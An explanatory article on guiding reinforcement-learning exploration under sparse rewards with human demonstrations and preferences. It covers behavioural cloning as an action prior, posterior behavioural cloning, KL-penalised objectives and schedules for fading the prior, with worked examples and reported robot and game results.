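# Using human demonstrations and preferences to guide exploration when rewards are rare

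## Why do agents fail when rewards are rare, and what do people know that helps?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Researchers have trained game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. Somebody has to decide what earns a reward, and for many tasks the simplest choice is to give 1 for finishing and 0 for everything else. But an agent that never finishes the task by chance receives only zeros, which give it no information about what to do differently.

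People rarely start a new task knowing as little as an agent does. Someone playing an unfamiliar video game already knows that keys open doors and that spikes hurt, so they try sensible things first. Researchers have found many ways to pass some of this knowledge to an agent, such as recordings of an expert doing the task, statistical models of what an expert would probably do, live corrections, and judgements about which of two attempts went better. In most of these methods, the reward still defines success, and the human input narrows down what the agent tries.

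### Twenty rooms with four doors

Suppose a game character is walking through a building. Every room has four doors, each leading to a room the character has not seen before, and the walk ends after 20 doors. Only one sequence of doors ends at a treasure, and the rest end in an empty room.

The room where the character stands is the *state*, and the door it takes is the *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state. One walk from the entrance to the last room is a *rollout*, also known as an episode or a trajectory, and its total reward is its *return*. (Many algorithms give later rewards slightly less weight, but this doesn't affect anything here.) In this building, the return is 1 for finding the treasure and 0 otherwise, so this is a *sparse reward*. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025), which presents a method for learning from a handful of demonstrations,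 uses the term for a reward that is zero for most state-action pairs and non-zero only on success or failure.

An agent that picks doors uniformly at random finds the treasure with probability (1/4)^20 per rollout. Since rollouts are independent, the average number needed to find it once is the inverse of that probability, 4^20, or about 10^12. At one rollout per second, that would take roughly 35,000 years.

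Now suppose the agent starts with some idea of which doors look right and picks the correct one with probability 0.8 in every room. The chance of success per rollout becomes 0.8^20, about 0.0115, and the expected number of rollouts falls to about 87, which takes a minute and a half at the same speed.

Errors in the agent's initial idea compound across rooms as quickly as advantages do. If the probability of choosing the right door is 0.7 per room, the expected number of rollouts rises to about 1,250, and at 0.5 it is about a million. Even one bad room can greatly increase the number. If the agent gives the right door a probability of 0.8 in nineteen rooms but only 0.01 in the twentieth, it needs about 6,900 rollouts on average, and if it gives that door no probability at all, it will never find the treasure. *Coverage* is the extent to which a policy gives real probability to the actions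 needed for success, and it is missing in that last case.

Many learning algorithms estimate *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total future reward from taking that action and then following the policy. In the last room on the winning path, the right door has a Q-value of 1 and the other three have 0. Back at the entrance, under uniform guessing, the right door has a Q-value of 1/4^19, or about four in a trillion, and the wrong doors again have 0. An agent can't detect a gap that small with any practical amount of experience. Under the better-informed policy, the right door at the entrance has a Q-value of 0.8^19, or about 0.014, which the agent can detect with a few hundred rollouts.

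### Why noise and novelty are not enough

The most common way to make an agent explore is to add randomness to its choices. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. Before the first success, the estimated Q-values usually give the agent no basis for preferring one action over another. *Langevin DQN* (2020) notes that an agent that starts with uninformative value estimates picks every action uniformly at random until it first reaches the reward, whatever the value of ε.

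An agent that explores at random is unlikely to find a reward that takes many correct moves in a row to reach. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a boat that starts in the top left corner of an N by N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right each time. A chest lies in the bottom right corner, and the boat reaches it only by moving right N times in a row. Random moves succeed with probability (1/2)^N, so for N = 50 the agent needs about 10^15 episodes on average. An agent can instead solve the problem within N episodes if it remembers which moves took it right and assumes, until it learns otherwise, that the chest holds treasure, because in every episode it learns how to get at least one cell further.

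So a sparse reward alone does not mean that an agent will fail without human help. The agent in the twenty-room building needs 10^12 rollouts because it guesses blindly. But that building is also much harder to explore than the grid. Its paths never rejoin and no room contains a clue to where the treasure is, so even an agent that never repeated a sequence would have to try half of the possible sequences on average.

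Real problems fall somewhere in between. The standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To collect the first reward, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, and climb a third ladder to a key (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). DQN, the algorithm that began deep reinforcement learning on Atari games, scored 0 on this game with ε-greedy exploration after 200 million frames, or more than a month of continuous play.

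*Novelty bonuses* were the main answer to rare rewards. The designer adds a multiple of a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states to the task reward. In a simple version, the bonus is one divided by the square root of the number of earlier visits. Large games almost never show the same screen twice, so *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced the count with an estimate from a model of which screens are likely, and one run reached 6,600 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Later, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared different bonuses with the same learning algorithm. The newer bonuses brought no significant improvement on the hard games, and on games where exploration was easy, a bonus could leave the agent worse off than ε-greedy.

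Rewarding novelty can mislead an agent because new things are not always useful. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which agents in a maze could switch a television to a random channel. The television drastically slowed agents whose bonus came from unpredictable observations, though some eventually reached the goal reliably. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, work out an example exactly. At startup, an agent can either inspect a machine, which reveals whether its alarm will ever ring but leaves its display off, or play with the display, which shows random digits and colours. With a count-based bonus and any horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection.

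One remedy for the problem of randomness is to reward the agent for *learning progress*, meaning improvement in its predictions, so that the reward stops when it can improve no further. With one such method, in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), the agent made meaningful progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while the comparison methods took more than 40 million. But a large world also contains endless things that the agent could learn and has no use for. According to *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), an agent driven by curiosity alone "may spend its lifetime gathering irrelevant information". In the twenty-room building, a novelty bonus would send the agent through a trillion new and empty rooms.

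Novelty has worked better as a guide to search than as a reward. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of a game with random actions. When the player dies in one copy, they restart it from the saved state of the best surviving copy, judged by score and then by novelty. Afterwards, they train a policy on the best trajectories. The resulting policies averaged 196,312 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 8,152 for a well-known novelty bonus, and needed no human demonstrations. This is strong evidence that human guidance is unnecessary in some famous hard cases. However, the method requires a simulator that can return to any saved state, and a physical robot cannot do this. For three tasks with a simulated robot hand, they also used a small piece of human knowledge about where to look, by adding a reward during the search for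 first touching the door handle, the hammer or the ball.

### What players bring to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps by changing a game so that players could no longer rely on it. They built a small platform game, modelled on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink enemy. Then they redrew the graphics, leaving the underlying structure, the reward and the shortest route unchanged. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than once. The players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal.

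| Knowledge the version disrupted | What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original game | 1.8 minutes |
| What objects mean | Drew objects and ladders as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| What objects mean, reversed | Drew dangers as coins and ice cream, the key and door as dangers | 6.1 minutes |
| That distinct objects are worth visiting | Hid the plain blocks among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
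| What one can stand on or climb | Filled empty space with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| That similar things behave alike | Gave every platform and ladder its own look, on top of the previous change | 7.6 minutes |
| How to use a ladder | Made climbing require alternating left and right keys | 3.6 minutes |
| All the visual knowledge about objects | Combined the visual changes | About 20 minutes |
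| Which way things fall | Rotated the whole game by 90 degrees | About 3 minutes |
| What the keys do | Reversed the arrow keys | About 3 minutes |

The most general knowledge mattered most. Players coped fairly well without knowing what a key looks like, as long as they could see that an object was there. When decoys hid which things were objects, they took more than four times as long as in the original game. Knowing what objects meant also guided exploration. Nearly everyone went to the key before the door in the original, but only 42 of 120 did when the objects were plain blocks. In the hardest version, players wandered almost at random and died about 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep people playing, so the 20-minute average may well understate its difficulty.

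Dubey and colleagues checked whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see by testing a reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the agent. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the climbable surfaces made no significant difference to its performance. Only removing visual similarity slowed it, by a factor of nearly two. The researchers attributed this to the agent's image-processing network, which is designed to treat similar-looking patches alike. In a pilot with another small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 with uninformative ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either.

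Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In a final small game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal, and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward because it happened to find bonuses in places that looked empty.

The gap between people and agents that learn from scratch has persisted. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median person solved 9 of 10 new games within ten lives, while a standard deep reinforcement learning agent did not complete a single level. Some machines now start with broad knowledge of their own. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, found that language models with explicit reasoning worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in about as many steps as people, while deep reinforcement learning needed orders of magnitude more. People still solved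 more levels. Prior knowledge can sometimes reveal a rule before any feedback arrives, but only for a small share of rules. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked players to think aloud and found that people correctly identified 4% of the game mechanisms before first triggering them, and language-model agents between 7% and 11%. Most of the time, prior knowledge only suggests what to try, and players have to learn the result from the game.

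A machine's knowledge can guide another machine's learning, but it fails in the same way Dubey's players did. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) used a model trained on images and text to pick promising clips from an agent's past attempts. The agent trained on those clips more often and learned faster. When they replaced the objects in the clips with noise patterns but left the agent's own view unchanged, the agent did no better than with a standard method that ignores meaning.

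### How people pass it on

The most direct way to share knowledge of a task is to do it. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person or other expert doing the task, usually as a series of states with the action taken in each. An agent can learn to predict those actions, which is known as behavioural cloning. Sometimes the recording lacks the actions, as in a video of someone cooking, and the agent has only the states the person reached.

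Other forms of guidance require less of the person. A *preference comparison* is a judgement about which of two states or rollouts is better or nearer the goal. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, collected these judgements from non-experts and used them to choose where a robot should explore from next. In an *intervention*, a person watches the agent and takes over when it goes wrong. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, survey these and several other forms, including simple signals of approval and naming intermediate goals. They stress that judging a task takes less skill than doing it. In one study they cite, an agent trained on its trainers' approval learned to play better than the trainers did.

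A learning algorithm needs this knowledge as numbers. A *prior* is a probability distribution fixed before the evidence comes in. An *action prior* is a distribution over actions, fixed before the agent learns the task, that describes what an expert would probably do. In the twenty-room building, the action prior assigns the right door a probability of 0.8. Suppose the other three doors share the remaining 0.2 equally, at about 0.067 each.

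As the agent learns, its policy moves away from the prior, and the usual measure of how far is the *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence*. This is the average logarithm of the policy's probability for an action divided by the prior's, with each action weighted by how often the policy takes it. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. A policy that always takes the right door has a divergence of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, from the prior, while one that always takes a particular wrong door has a divergence of ln(1/0.067), or 2.7. If the prior gave some door zero probability, any policy that used that door would have an infinite divergence. Swapping the two distributions generally gives a different number.

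In this example, the exponential of the total divergence is the expected number of rollouts needed to find the treasure. Over 20 rooms, the policy that always finds the treasure has a total divergence of 20 × 0.223 = 4.46 from the expert-like prior, and e^4.46 is about 87 rollouts. Its total divergence from uniform guessing is 20 × ln 4 = 27.7, and e^27.7 is about 10^12 rollouts. Both match the waiting times above.

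## How is an expert's behaviour turned into a prior over actions?

In the twenty-room building, the agent started with a prior that gave the right door a probability of 0.8. In practice, the usual way to estimate such probabilities from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions. The cloned policy can perform the task directly or serve as the action prior for later learning.

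### Copying by counting

Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, write the objective as the average of log π(a | s) over all the state–action pairs in the demonstrations, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. Training maximises this average. The logarithm penalises the policy heavily for giving a low probability to an action the expert took, and infinitely for giving it zero. But there is no penalty for giving zero probability to an action that never appears in the demonstrations.

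When the states and actions are few enough to list, the best policy under this objective copies the expert's action frequencies in each state. If the expert visited a room ten times and took the left door seven times, the policy takes the left door with probability 0.7. In a room that appears in no demonstration, all choices of action probabilities score equally under the objective, and the usual convention is to choose actions uniformly at random.

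*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound on how far behavioural cloning falls short of the expert. In a task with S states, H steps per episode and T demonstrations, the clone's average return is below the expert's by at most a constant times H²S log T / T. No method that uses only demonstrations can guarantee a much smaller gap. The bound grows with the square of H because a longer episode has more places to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil more of the steps after it.

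### When experts go left or right

A robot that relies on a camera will almost never encounter the same state twice, so counting how often the expert took each action in each state doesn't work. Instead, a neural network takes in the state and outputs a distribution over actions, and the designer has to choose the form of that distribution.

Suppose a robot arm has to get past a post. Half of the experts swing it left (action −1) and half swing it right (action +1). Any action between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the post.

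A network trained to output a single action by minimising squared error will predict the average, 0, and hit the post every time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes the same problem in grasping, where averaging valid grasps can produce an invalid one.

A *Gaussian network* outputs a mean and a variance, which define a bell curve over actions. The best fit to these experts has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its most likely action is therefore one that no expert took, and 38% of the actions sampled from it hit the post. It does try both sides, though, and it is easy to work with because the exact probability of any action can be computed. The single peak also causes trouble when the policy learns from reward. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a test with goals on opposite sides of the agent, in which a Gaussian policy barely moved from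 the midpoint.

Another option is to make a finite list of possible actions and score each one separately. Biza, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics*, did this for a simulated arm that stacks blocks by picking or placing at any of 8,100 points on a grid. Their network gave each point a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be a good choice in at least one of the tasks that experts had already solved. When the agent explored, it chose uniformly among the points that scored above a threshold. A threshold of around 0.1 generally worked best. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so left and right can both score highly while the middle scores low. However, the threshold discards any information about which of the remaining actions experts prefer, and it gives every action below it a probability of zero.

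For each of 16 stacking tasks, Biza and colleagues built the prior from experts on the other 15 and used it to guide exploration. The agent learned 14 tasks with a success rate of at least 90%, compared with three using random exploration and four using a simple rule that restricted it to points where there was an object. After further training with noisier images, eight of the policies succeeded in 68 of 80 attempts on a real robot arm. The agent failed to learn two of the 16 tasks, even though the prior alone succeeded in 1% to 4% of attempts on them.

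Lists also lose precision. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) points out that they round continuous movements to the nearest entry and can separate dimensions that need to stay coordinated, such as two joints that must move together.

A *diffusion model* does not need the list. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trains one by adding random noise to a demonstrated action and having a network predict the noise from the noisy action and what the robot sees. To choose an action, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. In the post example, a starting value slightly below zero tends to drift towards −1 and one slightly above zero towards +1. About half of the samples end up on each side, and very few in the middle.

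Chi and colleagues tested this on Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place and can go round the block on either side. The diffusion policy learned both routes and kept to one in each rollout. Two earlier methods favoured one side, and a third did not keep to either. The diffusion policy also generates a whole sequence of movements and carries out several before generating a new sequence, which helps it keep to the same route. Across 15 tasks, it improved on the best earlier methods by 46.9% on average.

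This flexibility has drawbacks. A diffusion model defines its probabilities only implicitly, so drawing an action is easy but calculating its probability is hard. *Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (2026) adds that a more expressive family of policies can be harder to learn from limited data. Even so, Dong and colleagues found that diffusion policies improved more than Gaussian ones when robots repeatedly retrained on their own attempts.

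*CEIP* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2022) keeps the demonstrations and searches them while the agent acts. At each step, the agent finds the recorded state closest to its own and looks up the state that came next in that recording. A network then proposes actions for reaching that next state. Before any reinforcement learning, this network can only produce a bell curve over actions, but that does little harm here because the next state lies either to the left or to the right of the post, so the network never has to average the two.

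A simple search can trap the agent, because if an action fails to move it, the agent finds the same recorded state again and repeats the action. Yan and colleagues therefore penalise any next state the agent has already looked up, and those before it in the same recording, which pushes the agent forward. On three sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, the method improved on earlier ones, in some cases with a single demonstration of the target task plus recordings of other tasks. The search needs a sensible measure of distance between states, which is much easier to define for joint positions than for camera images.

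### Why a good imitator can be a poor explorer

A model that can represent both routes will not necessarily learn both. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared single-action policies with flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion models, on 28 benchmarks. Earlier comparisons had often given the single-action policies weaker networks. When both used the same networks, the single-action policies did about as well on most tasks and fell behind mainly on tasks that needed high precision.

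Pan and colleagues then looked for separate clusters of left and right actions in Push-T, at the point where the two routes are equally good, but found only one cluster, leading to one side. Replacing the flow model's action with the average of 64 samples lowered its success rate only from 97% to 95%. Averaging a mix of left and right actions would have lowered it far more. They attribute the single cluster to high-dimensional observations and few demonstrations, which mean that the data rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. The network can therefore learn to go left from one position and right from another a few millimetres away.

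This is hard to reconcile with Chi and colleagues' result on the same task, but other evidence also suggests that cloned policies produce a narrow range of actions. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) found in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* that actions from one cloned policy, even an expressive one, varied much less than actions pooled from three policies trained on the same data.

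An imitator can get by with one good action per state. But if that action fails, further learning depends on trying something else, and the clone may have nothing else to try. Wagenmaker and colleagues made this precise with a definition. A policy π achieves *demonstrator action coverage* with parameter γ > 0 if, for every state s and action a (and at every time step),

π(a | s) ≥ γ × π_E(a | s),

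where π_E is the expert's true policy. With γ = 0.5, for example, the policy gives every action at least half the probability that the expert gives it. In any given state, it then needs at most 1/γ times as many tries as the expert, on average, to take a particular action.

Suppose an expert takes some necessary action on 10% of visits to a state, perhaps because it is only needed when an object has slipped. If the demonstrations include ten visits, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of them includes the action. The clone then gives it a probability of zero, so no γ above zero satisfies the definition. More practice with the clone doesn't help, because it never takes the action and so produces no data on the action's value. If a task has five such states, each with ten recorded visits, there is only about a 12% chance that the clone gives all five actions a nonzero probability.

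Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that such gaps can make the expert's performance unreachable. For any small shortfall ε, they construct two tasks and an expert. With fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that every policy limited to the clone's actions falls short of the expert by more than ε. A learner's average return also stays at least 0.5 below the best possible on at least one of the two tasks, however many rollouts it collects with the clone. This is a worst case, and the proof does not show how often real tasks resemble it.

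Making the clone act at random some of the time gives every action some probability, but it also hurts performance in states where the clone already chooses the right action. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, on some tasks, a policy that must stay within ε of the expert's return can act at random at most 32ε of the time. With A possible actions, its coverage is then at most 64ε/A, so the clone can explore less when it has to perform closer to the expert's level.

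### Allowing for what the expert might have done

Wagenmaker and colleagues address this by adding randomness only where the demonstrations leave the expert's behaviour uncertain. In the earlier example of a state with ten visits, suppose there are two possible actions and the expert takes the necessary one with unknown probability p. Before seeing any data, we treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is a *uniform prior*. An expert with a given p would miss the action ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10, so after ten misses small values of p are more likely than large ones, though large values remain possible. This updated distribution is the *posterior*.

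The most likely single value of p is 0, and this is the one that cloning picks. The average value of p over the whole posterior is 1/12, or about 8%. A policy that uses this average takes the necessary action almost as often as the expert does, and its coverage in this state is (1/12)/0.1, or about 0.83. For A possible actions, the general formula is

(times the expert took the action + 1) / (visits to the state + A).

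With plenty of data, the added terms have little effect, and the policy nearly matches the behaviour-cloned one. For example, if the expert visited a state 1,000 times without taking an action, that action's probability would be 1/1,002.

The formula can also spread probability too thinly. If there are 100 actions and the expert took the same one on all ten visits, the posterior average gives that action only 11/110, or 10%. To get their guarantee, Wagenmaker and colleagues mix a small share of the posterior policy into the clone. The share is one divided by the largest of A, H and log(HT). In the two-action example with 20-step episodes, the share is 1/20, so the necessary action would get roughly 1/240 instead of 1/12.

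This mixture has the same bound on its shortfall from the expert as cloning. For actions that the expert rarely takes, it guarantees coverage of about 1/(A + H), ignoring logarithms. Unlike the coverage from uniform noise, this guarantee does not shrink towards zero as demonstrations accumulate. No method that always imitates as well as cloning can guarantee coverage of more than about 1/A.

Robots have continuous actions, so Wagenmaker and colleagues approximate the posterior. They resample the demonstrations at random many times, with some recordings repeated and others missing, and train a simple network on each sample. Where the networks predict different actions, the demonstrations provide little evidence of what the expert would do. They then train a diffusion policy on the original demonstrations, but add noise to each recorded action in proportion to how much the predictions differ.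 This procedure, called *posterior behavioural cloning* (PostBC), needs no rewards until the robot starts to practise.

The approximation is weaker than the counting version when, say, ten visits to exactly the same state all show the same action. Every resample then shows that action too, so the networks tend to make similar predictions. The noise is also centred on the expert's action, so exploration is more likely to find a slightly different grasp than a completely different route.

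### What the wider prior gained

Wagenmaker and colleagues compared PostBC with ordinary cloning and with a version that added the same amount of noise everywhere. They used two sets of simulated robot tasks, Robomimic and Libero, which gave a reward only for success. In one test, the robot made 2,000 practice attempts and learned a Q-function from its successes and failures. Afterwards, at each step, it sampled several actions from its cloned policy and took the one with the highest Q-value. The table gives success rates in per cent.

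| Task | Cloning, before practice | PostBC, before practice | Cloning, after | Equal noise, after | PostBC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Lift | 71.0 | 69.7 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Robomimic Can | 43.1 | 44.7 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 17.9 | 18.1 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 22.2 | 23.5 | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |

PostBC barely reduced performance before reinforcement learning began, and it helped most on Libero, where a single policy had to learn 16 tasks from camera images. On Can and Square, it did only slightly better than equal noise. With two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PostBC needed roughly half as many samples as cloning to reach 75% success on some Robomimic tasks.

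Wagenmaker and colleagues used a real robot arm to record ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. They then let the robot practise that task 100 times, and practise picking up a banana, for which it had no demonstrations, another 100 times. Practice raised the cloned policy's successes on the corn task from 3 to 5 out of 20, and PostBC's from 7 to 13. On the banana task, the cloned policy improved from 2 to 10 and PostBC from 4 to 16. With only 20 trials each, the final difference on the banana task could be luck, but both results are in the same direction as those from the simulations.

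On Lift, PostBC's wider prior helped by giving the Q-function better options to choose from, not by collecting better experience during practice. Wagenmaker and colleagues used one policy to collect the practice attempts and another to propose actions afterwards. When the cloned policy collected the attempts and PostBC proposed the actions, success was 82.7%, about the same as using PostBC for both. With the roles reversed, success was only 29.4%.

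PostBC has also struggled when the new task differs too much from the demonstrations. In *TMRL*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested policies on moving a cube from starting positions outside the training data. Neither cloning nor PostBC succeeded from any of these positions, however many attempts they had. Hong and colleagues argue that separate noise at each step makes a robot dither instead of trying a different movement.

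The method instead adds noise to the policy's input. The noise makes similar situations harder to distinguish, so the policy proposes movements that experts made in any of them. With enough noise, it will propose any movement in the data. During practice, the agent learns how much noise to use at each moment. This brought success on the cube task close to 100%. A real robot arm almost always reached for a carrot when it was supposed to pick up a sausage. After training, the policy used a lot of noise at first, to prevent this, and less once the arm was holding the sausage. Across three real tasks, success became nearly perfect within an hour of practice.

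Coverage also depends on when training stops. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) measures how often a cloned robot policy succeeds at least once in k attempts from the same starting position, averaged over positions. Suppose a policy succeeds 50% of the time from one position and 10% from another, and further training changes these rates to 70% and 0%. Average success rises from 30% to 35%, but the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, averaged over the two positions, falls from 98% to 50%.

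Sun and colleagues found that as cloning continued in simulated tasks, average success held steady or improved, while the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts peaked and then fell. Policies saved earlier, with similar average success but better coverage, improved more with later practice. On a real-world version of Push-T with 680 training demonstrations, the policy saved after 46 passes through the data beat the one saved after 200, even on single attempts.

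Sun and colleagues also tested PostBC, which preserved more coverage but lowered the success rate of single attempts on some tasks. They suggest that a noisy action may no longer suit its observation. When they trained a model to generate new observations and actions together, the resulting policies kept their coverage and succeeded on single attempts at least as often as ordinary cloning.

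## How does an action prior change what the agent tries?

A cloned policy used as a prior gives an agent a reasonable idea of what an expert would do, but the agent still has to weigh this against the rewards it collects. If it gives the prior too little weight, it goes back to exploring without guidance. If it gives the prior too much weight, it never improves on the expert and can't recover where the prior is wrong.

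The usual compromise is a *KL penalty*. The agent still maximises reward, but with a penalty for moving away from the prior. Other methods add the expert's action to the agent's own, or sample candidate actions from the prior and use Q-values to choose among them.

### The cost of leaving the prior

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, give the standard form of the objective. At each step, the agent collects

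reward − α × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the prior, and the number α sets the price of disagreeing with the prior.

For a single decision, this objective has an exact solution. The agent chooses its probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π₀(a)].

Now define a new distribution,

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = α log [π*(a) / π₀(a)] + α log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the prior and leaves

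α log Z − α KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the agent's policy π. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the prior multiplied by exp(Q/α) and rescaled.

Suppose the prior gives one action a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, but the first has a Q-value of 0 and the second a Q-value of 1. At α = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so the agent takes the second action about 23% of the time. At α = 0.25, the second weight rises to 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.5, and the agent takes that action about 86% of the time.

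When all the Q-values are equal, the exponentials cancel and the best policy is the prior itself. This is why the penalty helps when rewards are rare. Until an agent in the twenty-room building first finds the treasure, it picks doors from the prior, so it needs about 87 rollouts to find the treasure instead of 10^12. With a uniform prior, the penalty becomes a bonus for acting randomly, which many algorithms already include, and the agent picks doors at random until its first success.

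If the prior gives an action zero probability, the agent never tries it, however high its Q-value is. Posterior behavioural cloning widens the prior to avoid such gaps.

In a task with many steps, the same formula holds in every state, except that the Q-value must also subtract the penalties the agent expects to incur later. These penalties add up. In the twenty-room building, a policy that always finds the treasure has a total divergence of 4.46 from the prior, so at α = 1 it incurs a penalty of 4.46 for a reward of 1. The best policy at α = 1 finds the treasure only 3% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the prior. At α = 0.25 the best policy succeeds 39% of the time, and at α = 0.1 more than 99%. A value of α that seems low for one decision can therefore stop an agent from improving much on a long task with a single reward at the end.

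### Which distribution comes first

The KL divergence in this objective takes the policy as its first argument, so the penalty is infinite if the policy uses an action with zero probability under the prior, but comparatively small if it drops an action that the expert often took.

Some algorithms put the prior first and use KL(π₀ ‖ π), which weights each action by its prior probability. The penalty is then infinite if the policy drops any action that the expert took, but finite if it adds a new one. For example, if a policy moves half of its probability to an action the expert never took and halves the probability of every other action, the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas it would be infinite with the policy first.

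The table gives the best probability for the second action in the earlier example under each version.

| α | Policy first | Prior first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% |

As the penalty weakens, the policy-first version soon stops taking the expert's favourite action, while the prior-first version still takes it 9% of the time at α = 0.1. These continued tries are wasteful if the action is useless, but helpful if its value only becomes clear later.

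Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, put the prior first when they trained an agent to play the video game Minecraft, to preserve skills that had not yet earned any reward. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, put the policy first for the same game, to keep their agent within the range of reasonable behaviour. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, point out that an earlier paper reported one order while its code used the other, and that the choice noticeably affected performance.

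### Letting the prior fade

With a fixed penalty for departing from the prior, the best policy is always a compromise between the reward and the prior. Baker and colleagues found that a high penalty kept their agent from pursuing the reward properly, while a low one failed to protect the skills it had learned from people. They set the penalty's weight to 0.2 at the start and multiplied it by 0.9995 after every round of training, which halves it about every 1,400 rounds. The prior therefore has the most influence early on, when the agent has little other guidance, and hardly any by the end.

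*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) criticizes schedules for reducing the prior's influence because the right speed is hard to know in advance. Its priors are hand-built robot controllers, which are reliable but rarely optimal. The method combines the controller's proposed action with the learned policy's and gives more weight to whichever is more certain in the current state, rather than fading the controller out at the same speed everywhere. The controller therefore keeps control in unfamiliar states after the policy has taken over in familiar ones.

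Some evidence also supports a moderate, constant penalty. Serra-Gomez and colleagues varied its strength on simulated control tasks with many joints. With intermediate values, the agent learned faster and reached better final performance than with either extreme, and it solved some tasks that it failed at both extremes. However, their prior came from a planner that improved along with the agent. A prior cloned from a fixed set of recordings does not improve, so a constant penalty for departing from it may do more harm.

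Sood, Nakhwa and colleagues (2025), in *APEX*, use a schedule without any KL penalty. They train simulated legged robots to walk like animals, and they add the demonstrated joint angles directly to the policy's output:

executed action = policy's action + c × demonstrated action.

An untrained network produces outputs close to zero, so at first the robot makes small variations on the demonstrated movement. In the experiments with four-legged robots, the multiplier c starts at 1 and halves about every 6,900 steps. As c shrinks, the policy has to supply more of the movement, and eventually all of it. The learning algorithm treats the added action as part of the robot's surroundings. Sood and colleagues prove that this leaves the estimated direction of improvement unbiased, as long as the added action does not depend on the policy's parameters.

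APEX earned 87% more reward on trotting and 73% more on cantering than a standard method that rewards the robot for matching the recordings, even though APEX trained for 2,000 rounds and the standard method for at least 10,000. On pacing, APEX earned only 2% more. The comparison used a version of the standard method that, like APEX, doesn't give the policy the reference movement while the robot walks. A real four-legged robot trained with APEX trotted over 10 cm stairs in all five attempts, although the demonstrations showed only flat ground.

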